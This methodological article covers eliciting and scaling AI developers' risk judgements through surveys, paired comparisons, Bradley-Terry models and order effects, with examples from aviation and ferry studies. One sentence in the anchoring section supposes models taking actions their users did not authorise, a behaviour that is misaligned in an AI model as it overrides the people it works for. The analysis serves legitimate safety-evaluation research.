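Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to judge 50 statements about what companies building artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. The 51 who replied rated each statement from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"), and could also answer "I don't know".

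On average they agreed with all 50. The mean for individual statements ran from 0.4 to 1.9, with an overall mean of 1.39, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed any disagreement. The five most popular practices all had means of 1.8 or 1.9:

- assessing risk before deployment
- testing for dangerous capabilities
- commissioning outside audits of models
- restricting unsafe uses
- red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses

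A company that could adopt only two of the five practices would learn almost nothing from the survey about which two to pick. The ratings were more useful at the bottom of the list, where they had room to differ. The lowest mean, 0.4, was for notifying other AI companies before deploying a powerful model, and the next lowest, 0.6, was for avoiding sudden jumps in capability.

Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, because the statements didn't specify exactly how a company would carry out each practice. They consider the high agreement useful, since it identifies practices with broad support that others can work out in detail. The agreement may also be partly genuine, because the researchers took their statements from what companies already did or planned, proposals in the literature and discussions with experts, so they had little reason to include bad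 ideas.

Forced choices would have separated the top five, but comparing all 1,225 pairs would have taken hours, whereas the median respondent finished the actual survey in 11 minutes. Forced choices would also have hidden the main finding, because one practice in every pair has to lose even if everybody strongly supports both. A practical compromise is to collect ratings for the whole list and then ask for forced choices among the items that tie at the top.

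Ratings also mix a person's opinion with how that person uses the scale. In the same survey, respondents from AI companies had a mean agreement of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. Company staff may have supported the practices more, or they may have been readier to tick "strongly agree". When Schuett and colleagues tested each statement separately, they found no significant differences between the groups, though they could have missed some with only 13 respondents from academia. The same ambiguity arises when two teams in a staff survey give a model different average scores.

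### Ranking and best-worst choice

A ranking implies an answer for every pair. If an engineer ranks four models C, A, B, D from most to least risky, she considers C riskier than the other three, A riskier than B and D, and B riskier than D. That one ranking gives as many comparisons as six forced choices.

The six comparisons in a ranking are not quite equivalent to six separate answers. *Modeling heterogeneity in ranked responses by nonparametric maximum likelihood* (Francis, Dittrich and Hatzinger, 2010) describes two differences. A respondent who is ranking sees all the items at once, so the order of presentation may affect her differently, and a ranking can never contain a cycle. With four items there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of answers to the six forced choices, but only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 rankings. The other 40 sets each contain at least one cycle, so an engineer whose opinions match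 one of them has to change at least one of her answers to produce a ranking.

People who analyse rankings often discard some of the information in them. Francis and colleagues reanalysed a 2001 survey in which people across the European Union ranked six sources of information about science. The official report gave only the percentage who put each source first or second, which was 60.3% for television and 16.7% for the internet. That percentage doesn't distinguish first place from second, or third place from last. The bottom of a ranking can be as useful to a company as the top, because it identifies the models that staff worry about least.

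How rankings are analysed can also affect the result. One common approach assumes that people pick the top item, then the best of the rest, and so on down the list. Francis and colleagues note that assuming people start from the bottom instead gives different estimates from the same rankings. They avoid this by treating each ranking as a consistent set of paired comparisons.

Best-worst choice takes less work than comparing every pair. The respondent sees a small group of items and picks only the most and the least risky. In a group of four, these two picks settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. For example, 13 models make 78 pairs, and the models can be arranged into 13 groups of four so that every pair appears together exactly once. An engineer could then settle 65 of the 78 pairs by answering 13 questions with two picks each. However, a single careless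 pick affects three pairs, and cycles can appear only between groups, not within one.

### Why two formats can disagree about the same items

Forced choice, rating and ranking leave out different parts of the same opinion, but psychologists have found that changing the format can also reverse people's preferences. None of their experiments involved AI developers, and most concerned gambles, purchases or public policy.

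In the classic case, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with similar expected values. One bet in each pair was nearly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants first chose between the bets and later put a price on each one separately. Of the 173 participants in the first experiment, 127 gave the long shot a higher price in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

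A common explanation is that people pay more attention to information that is in the same units as their answer. A price is in dollars, so the $16 prize influences the price more than the choice. Similarly, an engineer who has to state the probability that an AI model will cause harm may give more weight to evidence that is already a percentage, such as a benchmark score, than she would if she only had to say which model is riskier.

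Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described a second cause, called the prominence effect, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). In one of their problems, participants considered two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost much more. About two thirds of those asked to choose picked that programme. Other participants saw the same programmes with one cost missing, and filled in the amount that would make the two equally good. Almost all of their answers implied that the cheaper programme was better. People tend to favour the option that is better on the most important attribute when they have to choose, perhaps because that is easy to justify, but they weigh the attributes more evenly when they have to set a matching value.

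For AI risk, the most important attribute may be how bad the worst outcome could be. An engineer asked which of two models is riskier might pick the one whose worst outcome is more severe, even if she considers that outcome extremely unlikely. If she rated the models one at a time, she might give more weight to how often each one misbehaves. The experiments predict this, but nobody seems to have tested it on developers.

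A third cause is whether people see the items together or alone. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked like new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered an average of $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller one. People who saw only one offered $20 for the larger dictionary and $24 for the smaller one. Few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, so the number meant little to them without a comparison, but they could tell that a torn cover was a defect without one.

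Capability scores, like the number of entries, are hard to judge on their own. An engineer can learn little from a single score of 62 on an unfamiliar hacking test, but she can easily react to a story about the model deleting someone's files. She might therefore rate a clumsy model as riskier when she sees the models separately, and a more capable one as riskier when she sees their scores side by side.

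The comparison is not always right. Seeing two models together makes a score easier to interpret, but it can also draw attention to a difference that hardly affects the risk. If two formats put the models in different orders, it is worth asking the staff which evidence they relied on each time.

### Turning choices into a scale

A list of choices doesn't record how far apart the items are, but statisticians can estimate the distances from how often people disagree. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the idea in 1927. He supposed that the impression an item makes on a person varies around an average, and that the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. The item with the lower average will often be chosen if the two averages are close, but almost never if they are far apart, so the share of choices each item wins indicates the distance between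 them.

Cattelan writes this as a formula:

P(i chosen over j) = F(μᵢ − μⱼ)

Here μᵢ and μⱼ are the two items' positions on the scale, and F is a curve that converts the difference between them into a probability. Thurstone's model uses the normal distribution, or bell curve. In the university example, London's position is 0.982 and Paris's is 0.561, a difference of 0.421. The normal distribution converts this into a 66% chance that a student prefers London. In the data, London won 199 of 303 answers, also 66%, when ties count as half a win for each side.

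The Bradley-Terry model uses a slightly different curve, which gives a simpler formula. Each item has a positive strength s, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the pair's total strength:

P(i over j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

If models A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the model predicts these choices:

- engineers call A riskier than B in 4 / (4 + 2) = 67% of comparisons
- they call B riskier than C in 2 / (2 + 1) = 67%
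- they call A riskier than C in 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%

In the Bradley-Terry model, the ratio of two items' strengths equals the odds that the first is chosen over the second. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 4 to 1. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the formula independently in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth report that the model usually gives nearly the same results as Thurstone's.

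The formula makes the strong assumption that one number per item is enough. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that n items have n(n − 1)/2 separate choice rates, while the model has only n − 1 numbers to adjust. With 15 items, 14 numbers have to account for 105 rates. This makes the model testable. If engineers in the example above called A riskier than C only 55% of the time, neither 4, 2 and 1 nor any other strengths would fit all three rates. The model also cannot represent a genuine cycle, but an extra term can account for an advantage to whichever item is presented first.

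Two further problems arise with a small group of developers. The first is that the method needs disagreement to estimate the distance between models. If all sixteen engineers call C riskier than B, and no other comparison contradicts them, a manager has good reason to trust that order, but the data put no upper limit on the distance between the two models. Cattelan notes the same problem in sport, where a player who wins every match gets an infinite estimated strength. Statisticians can get a finite estimate by adding a penalty for extreme values, but the distance then depends partly on the penalty they choose.

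The other problem is that a split vote has two possible meanings. If engineers judge A riskier than B in 67% of answers, they may all be unsure and leaning slightly towards A. Or two thirds may be certain that A is riskier and the rest equally certain that B is, perhaps because they were thinking of a different kind of harm. The basic model gives the same strengths in both cases. Fang and colleagues describe versions that divide respondents into groups and give separate strengths for each, but call them very difficult to analyse. Sixteen people would also provide little data for each group.

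Even when two methods of estimating strengths from the same answers give the same order, they can give different distances. In *An overview of Paired Comparison Methods*, Van Dorp applies two standard methods to nine experts' comparisons of nine types of vessel. Both methods ranked all nine types in the same order, with recreational vessels first and tankers last. But the top strength was about 94 times the bottom one under one method and about 60 times under the other.

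### Turning strengths into probabilities

A strength of 4 means that engineers comparing models A and C would choose A four times as often as C, not that A is four times as dangerous. To convert strengths into probabilities of harm, a company needs an anchor (at least one item whose risk it knows from other evidence) and an assumption about how risk grows with strength.

Imagine that model C is known to have a 1% chance of causing a serious incident in a year. The results for the other models depend on the assumption:

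| Assumed relation | C (strength 1) | B (strength 2) | A (strength 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk grows with the square root of strength | 1% | 1.4% | 2% |
| Risk is proportional to strength | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Risk grows with the square of strength | 1% | 4% | 16% |

All three rows fit the engineers' choices equally well, so more choices can't show which is right. A second anchor would help. If other evidence put A's risk at 16%, only the bottom row would fit. A third anchor would test whether the relation holds between the first two.

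Finding anchors is the hard part for AI. No model has a known probability of causing a catastrophe, so nothing would fix the level of a scale of catastrophic risk. Companies could more easily find anchors for frequent, minor problems, such as a model taking actions its user did not authorise. But using a scale anchored on minor problems to judge the risk of catastrophes would require the further assumption that the two rise together.

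### The aircraft wiring study

Engineers in other industries have tried to turn choices into strengths, and strengths into probabilities. Mazzuchi, Linzey and Brunin (2007), in *A Paired Comparison Experiment for Gathering Expert Judgment*, wanted to know how often electrical wires fail in different parts of an aircraft. They listed 13 factors, including wire thickness, vibration and exposure to fluids, which combine into 995,328 possible environments. Records of real failures covered very few of these environments.

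The researchers brought 14 wiring experts together for a day and gave them 15 realistic environments to compare. Each expert saw two environments at a time, with the differences shaded, and had to say which would make a wire fail sooner. That took 105 forced choices for broken wires and another 105 for short circuits.

The team then used the number of circular triads to test whether each expert's answers were more consistent than random ones. Although the experts were answering questions about their own field, five of the 14 failed at least one test. Three failed for both broken wires and short circuits, and two failed for broken wires only, which left nine experts for broken wires and eleven for short circuits. The remaining experts agreed with one another more than chance would explain, and a further test gave no reason to reject the Bradley-Terry model.

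For broken wires, the most dangerous environment contained a type of splice that is not sealed against its surroundings and had a strength of 0.265. The least dangerous used thick aluminium wire and had a strength of 0.008, a ratio of about 33 between the two. For short circuits the ratio was 21. Mazzuchi and colleagues describe the spread as a hundredfold, or two orders of magnitude, but their estimates are closer to one and a half orders of magnitude.

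The team had a mathematical reason for treating strength as proportional to the failure rate. If wires fail at random at a constant rate, the chance that a wire in environment i fails before one in environment j is:

rate of i / (rate of i + rate of j)

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula. If one environment causes two failures per million hours and another causes one, the first will produce the earlier failure in two out of three trials.

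However, the formula describes how wires fail, and experts' choices need not follow it. An expert who knew for certain that the first environment was twice as bad would choose it every time, rather than two times out of three. The Bradley-Terry method would then give a huge ratio instead of 2. The estimated strengths therefore depend on how easily experts can tell the environments apart, as well as on the failure rates. Similarly, if an AI developer's staff become better at recognising the riskier of two models, the estimated gap between the models will grow even though neither has changed.

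To extend the results beyond the 15 environments, Mazzuchi and colleagues asked the experts how much each factor would increase or reduce the risk, on a scale that went up to nine times. They then fitted an equation that predicted an environment's strength from its factors. The equation for broken wires explained 99.75% of the variation, but it used ten factors to fit only 15 data points, and the researchers acknowledge that they would expect such a close fit with so little data. The fit is therefore weak evidence that the equation would work for the other environments.

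The last step was to anchor the relative strengths to a known failure rate. One of the 15 environments resembled the wiring of emergency path lighting, for which American airlines must report failures. Its strength for broken wires was 0.048, so the most dangerous environment was about 5.5 times as bad. To use an invented figure, if emergency lighting wires broke once per million hours, the estimate for the most dangerous environment would be 5.5 breaks per million hours. Any error in the anchor carries over to every other estimate, so if the true rate for the lighting were three times as high, all the other rates would have to triple too.

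The team had not finished this step in 2007. In *Development of the Electrical Wiring Interconnection System Risk Assessment Tool*, a later report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Linzey, Traskos and Mazzuchi (2010) scaled the results with historical failures from that one environment. But they called the appropriateness of the scaling "questionable" and said that further research might be needed to validate the findings. They also proposed checking the equations against the US Navy's records of wire failures. The wiring engineers were still unsure of the final probabilities, even though they had an observable type of failure and official records to anchor their estimates.

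### The ferry study

*A Bayesian Paired Comparison Approach for Relative Accident Probability Assessment* (Szwed, van Dorp and colleagues, 2004) describes a 60-question survey of eight captains and first mates for a study of the Washington State Ferries. Each question presented two situations that differed in one respect, such as visibility, and asked which was more likely to end in a collision after a navigation failure, and by how much. Respondents circled a number on a scale that ran in both directions from 1 ("the same") to 9 times as likely. Van Dorp explains in his slides that the researchers didn't ask for probabilities because people have no natural feel for a chance such as one in a million, and experts rarely see enough accidents to develop one.

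The researchers' formula shows why comparisons cannot supply the missing level:

accident probability = P₀ × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Each x describes one condition, from 0 for the best case to 1 for the worst, and each β describes how much that condition matters. P₀ is the probability of an accident when every condition is at its best. When an expert compares two situations, she judges the ratio of their probabilities, and P₀ cancels out because it appears in both. Asking more of these questions could improve the estimates of β but would provide no information about P₀.

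The team needed data on real collisions to find P₀, but there had been only two in 11 years. If collisions happen independently at a steady rate, two in 11 years is consistent with a rate anywhere from about one every 45 years to two every three years. The experts' answers could not narrow that thirtyfold range.

The relative results look far more precise than the answers behind them. In one question, visibility fell below half a mile, and the eight experts said this made a collision 5, 5, 3, 9, 7, 9, 3 and 0.5 times as likely. After combining all the answers, the model estimated a ratio of about 5, with a 99% interval from 4.33 to 5.66. Six of the eight answers lie outside that interval. The interval is this narrow partly because the model treats an expert's errors on different questions as independent. If the experts shared a mistaken belief, the interval would be just as narrow but in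 the wrong place. Colleagues at an AI company could easily share such a belief.

In a separate set of forced choices, ferry captains and first mates compared 13 types of vessel, including their own company's ferries, by how much they would worry about meeting each one. Naval vessels worried them most, and their own company's ferries consistently worried them least. Szwed and colleagues accept that this could be a motivational bias, since the crews had reasons to make their own ferries look safe. Another explanation, which came up when the team presented the results to the state's independent panel on ferry safety, is that crews meet other ferries every day and know the people steering them, but don't know the naval captains. Either explanation would account for the same choices, so the comparisons could not show which was right. An AI company would face the same problem if its staff compared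 their own model with a competitor's and called the competitor's riskier.

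## How order changes the answer

If every engineer in a staff survey sees the company's own model before a competitor's, the order alone could affect which model they call riskier. Order can influence answers in four ways:

- *Position within a pair.* People favour whichever of two options comes first, or whichever comes last.
- *Position in a list.* An option gets more votes near the top of a long list than near the bottom.
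- *Earlier questions.* Answering one question changes the answer to the next.
- *Order of evidence.* People who read the same facts in a different order reach a different conclusion.

The evidence for all four comes from outside AI. In most of the experiments, students or members of the public answered questions about politics, family life or other people's characters.

### Position within a pair

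Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, combined 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys run between 1995 and 2000. In each experiment, about half of the respondents heard two answers in one order and the rest heard them in the reverse order. On average, an answer gained 2.19 percentage points when it came last. An advantage for the last answer, called a recency effect, was statistically significant in 19.2% of the experiments, and an advantage for the first, called a primacy effect, in only 1.8%.

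Most of the individual experiments were too small to detect an effect of this size. The average sample was 853 people, so about 430 heard each order, and the difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of about 3.4 points. With sixteen engineers, eight for each order, the standard error would be 25 points.

Holbrook and colleagues explain the effect by satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. A satisficing respondent considers one option, thinks of reasons to agree with it, and stops. On the telephone, hearing the second option interrupts any thoughts about the first, so the last option gets the most attention.

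The effect was larger when the question was hard to understand, when the options were full sentences, and when many other questions had come before. It was also larger among people with less education, with an average shift of 2.89 points for those who had not finished high school and 0.57 points for those with at least some college. This suggests that position might have little influence on AI developers. But deciding which of two AI models is riskier is probably harder than answering a typical Gallup question.

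Developers would also usually read a survey on a screen. With written questions, satisficing may favour the first option instead of the last, because readers can think about the first option for as long as they like before moving on.

Some studies find no position effect. Mattos and Ramos (2021), in *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package*, reanalysed an experiment in which people chose which of two images seemed to show more moisture. Participants saw every pair twice, with left and right swapped the second time. The estimated effect of position was −0.001 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from −0.054 to 0.056. Swapping the sides therefore probably changed the odds of choosing an image by less than about 12%, and perhaps not at all.

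Showing each pair both ways ensures that each image benefits equally often from any preference for one side, but it doesn't remove the preference. Mattos and Ramos concluded that it had been an effective control for order. However, a preference for the left side would still have shown up in their estimate, so their result is better evidence that participants had no such preference than that the control worked. People can also see moisture in a picture, and they may rely more on position when judging something as uncertain as risk.

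### Position in a list

*An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) analysed an experiment in the 1984 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. Respondents read a card listing 13 qualities and chose the three most desirable for a child to have. One group of 905 saw the qualities in the standard order, and another of 446 saw them in reverse.

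| Quality | Place on the standard list | Chosen by, standard list | Chosen by, reversed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1st | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Is honest | 3rd | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Has good sense and sound judgment | 5th | 38.6% | 40.8% |
| Is responsible | 10th | 34.1% | 33.4% |
| Is considerate of others | 11th | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Is a good student | 13th | 6.5% | 16.4% |

Good manners fell from the fifth most popular quality to the eleventh when it moved from the top of the list to the bottom. Honesty lost even more votes but stayed in first place because it started with a large lead. The qualities near the middle barely changed.

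Krosnick and Alwin suggest two reasons for this primacy effect besides satisficing. The first items may set the standard by which people judge the rest, and people may still be preoccupied with the earlier items when they reach the later ones. As in the telephone surveys, the effect was stronger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies.

The people who saw the standard list were better educated than the others, and Krosnick and Alwin think this difference made the effect look smaller than it was.

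Respondents also chose the three least important qualities, and order made almost no difference to those choices. Krosnick and Alwin think this is because people already knew the list by then and had three fewer items to consider. A company that asks staff which of 13 possible harms worry them most could therefore let them read the whole list once before choosing. This is an inference from one survey about children, but the extra reading would take only a minute or two.

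### Earlier questions

David Moore's *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects* (2002) describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked half of its respondents about President Bill Clinton and then Vice President Al Gore, and asked the other half in the reverse order. When Clinton came first, 50% of respondents called him honest and trustworthy, compared with 57% when he came second. For Gore, the figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. Gore's lead was 18 points when comparing the answers for whoever came first, but only 3 points when comparing the answers for whoever came second.

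A likely explanation is that people wanted to be consistent. Clinton and Gore were close political partners, so someone who had just called Gore honest may have felt some pressure to say the same about Clinton. Zheng Wang, who studies order effects, told Inside Science that people form opinions on complex issues according to the situation rather than holding fixed ones.

An earlier question can also widen the difference between answers. In another of Moore's examples, 41% of respondents called the Republican politician Newt Gingrich honest and trustworthy when his name came first, but only 33% did so after judging his colleague Bob Dole. Dole's figure rose from 60% to 64% when he came second. Respondents seem to have judged the second politician by comparison with the first. It is hard to predict which of these effects a question will have.

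There is, however, some regularity in how order changes pairs of yes-or-no answers. Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested a prediction on 70 national surveys, each with between 651 and 3,006 participants, and on two laboratory experiments. The prediction was that reversing two questions should not change the share of people who answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other:

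(yes to A, no to B) + (no to A, yes to B) = the same total in both orders

The surveys strongly supported this. In the Clinton and Gore poll, about 22% of those who gave an opinion on both men trusted one but not the other, whichever name came first. Order mainly changed how many people trusted both and how many trusted neither.

Wang and colleagues derived the prediction from the mathematics of quantum theory, which psychologists can use without assuming that the brain is a quantum system. Other researchers have since reproduced the pattern with ordinary probability, so the pattern doesn't show how people form their answers.

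Nobody has tested whether the pattern also holds for developers, but if it does, it could help a company interpret its surveys. Suppose the company asks staff whether model B crosses a threshold and then whether model C does. Reversing the order of the questions might change how many say "yes" to both, but not how many give different answers for the two models. The company could then trust the number of people who see a difference more than the number who think either model crosses the threshold, though the threshold number is usually the one it needs.

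### The order of the evidence

In *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), the psychologist Solomon Asch gave students a list of words describing a person. One group heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and another heard the same words in reverse order. When the list began with "intelligent", 32% thought the person was probably happy, compared with 5% when it began with "envious". In this primacy effect, the first words seem to have influenced how the students understood the later ones.

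Other experiments find a recency effect instead. The Psychonomic Society's *Disentangling our inner Schrödinger* describes a study in which people judged a politician's chance of winning a party's nomination after learning of one win and one loss. They always thought the nomination was more likely when they learned of the win last.

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn tried to explain both results in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). They proposed that people start with a belief and adjust it after each piece of evidence. The size of the adjustment depends on how much room the belief has to move:

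after good news: new belief = old belief + β × (1 − old belief) × strength of the evidence

after bad news: new belief = old belief − α × old belief × strength of the evidence

Here α is the person's sensitivity to bad news and β is their sensitivity to good news. Suppose an engineer is initially 50% confident that a model is safe enough to release. She reads a set of good test results and a report of a serious incident, each with a strength of 0.4, and α and β are both 1.

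| Order | After the first document | After both |
|---|---|---|
| Test results, then incident | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% | 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 42% |
| Incident, then test results | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 30% | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58% |

She has read the same two documents in both cases, but her final belief differs by 16 percentage points. Bad news has more effect on a confident person, so the incident lowers her confidence more when she reads about it after the test results have raised it.

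Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts this recency effect when people revise their opinion after every item. If they give a single opinion at the end of a short, simple series, as Asch's students did, the model predicts primacy. For a short series of complicated evidence, which is closer to what an engineer reads about an AI model, it predicts recency whether people give an opinion after every item or only at the end.

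Order also affects professionals' judgements. In *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990), Richard Tubbs, William Messier and Robert Knechel found that auditors evaluating a mixture of favourable and unfavourable evidence gave more weight to the items they saw later. Auditors are a useful comparison for AI developers because both have to decide whether an organisation's own records support its claims. But auditors usually work for outside firms, while developers judge a product they helped to make.

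### Measuring order in paired comparisons

The Bradley-Terry model can separate the effect of position from the difference between two items. Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver added a term for this in *On Extending the Bradley-Terry Model to Incorporate Within-Pair Order Effects* (1977). They multiplied the strength of the first item by a number, t:

P(first item chosen) = t × s₁ / (t × s₁ + s₂)

If t is 1, order has no effect. If t is 2, coming first doubles the odds that people choose an item, and if t is 0.5, coming first halves them.

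In a hypothetical survey, 56 engineers each say which of two models, A and B, is riskier. Half see A first and half see B first.

| Order | Engineers who choose A | Odds of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 21 of 28 | 21 / 7 = 3 |
| B first | 12 of 28 | 12 / 16 = 0.75 |

Let r be the ratio of A's strength to B's. When A comes first, the odds of choosing it are r × t, and when B comes first, they are r / t. Multiplying the two odds cancels t, and dividing them cancels r:

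r² = 3 × 0.75 = 2.25, so r = 1.5

t² = 3 / 0.75 = 4, so t = 2

According to this estimate, A is 1.5 times as strong as B, and coming first doubles a model's odds.

A company that used only one order would have got the wrong answer. If everyone had seen A first, A would have appeared three times as strong as B, which is twice the estimated ratio. If everyone had seen B first, B would have appeared riskier.

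Adding the two groups together gives 33 votes for A and 23 for B, or odds of 1.43. This is slightly below 1.5 because a strong position effect makes the combined vote more even. If t were 5 instead of 2, the expected combined odds would be only about 1.25. Counterbalancing the order stops position from favouring either model, but a company that wants to know how far apart the models are should still include t in its analysis.

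Even with 56 answers, the 95% intervals are wide. The interval for t runs from about 1.1 to 3.5, so there is reasonable evidence that order matters. The interval for r runs from about 0.85 to 2.6, so the engineers haven't established which model is riskier.

The result also depends on how position affects people. The Davidson-Beaver formula assumes that position changes everyone's odds in the same way. Suppose instead that nine engineers in each group can't tell the models apart and choose whichever comes first, while the other 19 ignore the order and favour A by 12 to 7. The votes would be the same, but the ratio among engineers with an opinion would be 1.7. Allowing a "no difference" answer would help identify the engineers who can't tell the models apart. The formula can still be used with such answers. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical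 Choice Models* (2026) explains that the order term leaves the weight given to ties unchanged.

A further assumption is that t is the same for every pair. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, questions this for chess, where playing white gives an advantage similar to coming first. In 11,802 games with a winner, he found some sign that strong players benefited more from playing white, though he calls the result less than conclusive. He therefore proposes a model in which the order effect can vary with the two players' average strength. Order might similarly influence developers more when both models seem dangerous than when both seem harmless, but a survey of sixteen people would have too little data to test this.

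### Counterbalancing with about sixteen respondents

Counterbalancing means showing each order equally often. For paired comparisons, a company can make two versions of the questionnaire, with every pair reversed in the second, and give each version to eight people. The software package *eba*, by Florian Wickelmaier, produces the lists of pairs for such versions. If the number of items is odd, it also makes each item come first as often as second within each list. With six models, each model appears in five pairs, so it can't come first and second equally often within one list, but it does across the two lists combined.

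Counterbalancing adds no questions, and it works better when staff compare several models. Sixteen people who each judge all 15 pairs of six models give 240 answers. If order has the same effect on every pair, all 240 help to estimate t, and the 95% interval could be as narrow as about 30% in either direction. That figure assumes the answers are independent. Cattelan warns that one person's answers to several comparisons may be related, so sixteen people giving 15 answers each provide less information than 240 people giving one each.

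An order effect is much harder to detect with a single threshold question. Suppose a company asks eight people the threshold question before they list the model's weaknesses, and eight people afterwards. Five of the 16 choose an answer above the lowest option, as in the first responses to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 survey, and four of those five had not yet listed any weaknesses. That is 50% of one group and 12.5% of the other, but random assignment alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 28% of the time. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if all five came from the same group, which random assignment would produce less than 3% of the time.

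The company could reuse the two versions of the survey for each new model and combine the results. After four surveys with different staff, it would have 32 answers for each order. The standard error of the difference would fall from about 25 points to 12.5, but the company could still detect only large effects.

Randomisation gives each person an order by chance. This helps with long lists, because 13 items have more than six billion possible orders, too many to counterbalance. With two orders, tossing a coin for each of sixteen people splits them eight to eight only 20% of the time, and 11 to 5 or worse 21% of the time. It is better to fix the group sizes and randomly choose who goes into each group. With eight items, a company can also prepare eight lists in which every item appears once in every position, and give each list to two people.

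Krosnick and Alwin point out that randomising the order turns a bias towards certain items into random error, but order still affects individual answers. The random error matters more in a small survey, where it is less likely to cancel out. They suggest shortening the list, or telling respondents that the question is difficult and needs extra concentration.

A third method is to show each person every pair twice, once in each order, as in the moisture experiment. This reveals whose answers depend on position. If an engineer calls A riskier when A comes first, and B riskier when B comes first, she has chosen the first model both times. One such reversal could be a careless mistake. But if she reverses her answer on six pairs and chooses the first model every time, position is a more likely explanation, because six careless mistakes would all favour the same position, whether first or second,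 only about 3% of the time.

Asking both versions doubles the number of questions, to 30 for six models. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would hide an order effect, so leaving some time between the two versions helps. The method doesn't work well for the order of evidence, because once people have read an incident report, it can affect their answers to both versions. To measure that effect, a company has to show the evidence to different people in different orders and compare their answers.

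### Orders that could affect a staff survey

Companies have to put models, questions and documents in some order, and an order that seems natural may influence the result. The following examples are untested inferences from the experiments above.

A company might always show the newest model first. If staff tend to favour the first option in written pairs, they would call the new model riskier too often. If the question were "Which model is safer?", the same tendency would make the new model look safer. With only two models, the company could not separate this effect from a real difference. Odds of 3 to 1 might mean that the new model is three times as strong and order has no effect, or that the models are equally strong and the order effect, t, is 3.

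With three models, it could in theory estimate t even if the newer model always came first. Suppose models A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, and t is 2. The odds would be 4 to 1 for A over B, 4 to 1 for B over C, and 8 to 1 for A over C. Without an order effect, the first two results would imply odds of 16 to 1 for A over C. Dividing 16 by 8 gives t, but only if the Bradley-Terry model is otherwise correct. Showing half of the staff the older model first would give much stronger evidence.

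Asking staff to list a model's weaknesses just before a threshold question could lower the number who say "yes", much as METR worried that the title and opening statement of Anthropic's survey might. The weaknesses would be fresh in their minds, and someone who had just described five failures might feel inconsistent saying that the model could replace a colleague. Still, asking about specific experiences first encourages people to base their judgement on evidence. Asking for both strengths and weaknesses would keep that benefit with less risk of biasing the answer.

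A company that wants to reassure its staff might show them favourable safety tests before a list of incidents. If Hogarth and Einhorn are right that people give more weight to what they read last when evidence is short and complicated, this order would make the model seem more dangerous, and the reverse order would make it seem safer. To limit this effect, some staff could read the tests first and others the incidents, and all of them could then look at both documents again, side by side, before answering.

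If a company can use only one question order, it should at least use the same one for every model. The results may still be biased, but differences between surveys will not come from a change in question order.

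## Cyclic judgements, their causes and how they are counted

An engineer who calls model A riskier than B, B riskier than C, and C riskier than A may have made a slip, changed her mind between questions, or followed a sensible rule that can produce a cycle. The company should respond differently in each case, but it usually can't tell them apart from a single set of answers.

### Transitivity when answers vary

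Transitivity is simple to check when everyone's answers are fixed. But people don't always answer the same question the same way twice, and colleagues often disagree, so psychologists also define transitivity for probabilities. Let P(A over B) be the probability that a respondent calls A riskier than B, and suppose that P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 50%.

- *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires P(A over C) to be at least 50% too.
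- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires P(A over C) to be at least as high as the larger of the other two probabilities.

For example, engineers might choose A over B 67% of the time and B over C 67% of the time. If they also choose A over C 80% of the time, their answers meet both conditions. If that figure is 55%, their answers meet only the weak condition. If it is 40%, their answers meet neither, because the majority choices form a cycle.

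The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent such a cycle, because in it one item beats another more than half the time only if its strength is greater. A cycle would need A's strength to exceed B's, B's to exceed C's, and C's to exceed A's, which is impossible. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that the same is true of any model that gives each item a fixed quality and adds the same kind of independent random variation to every item, as both Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model do.

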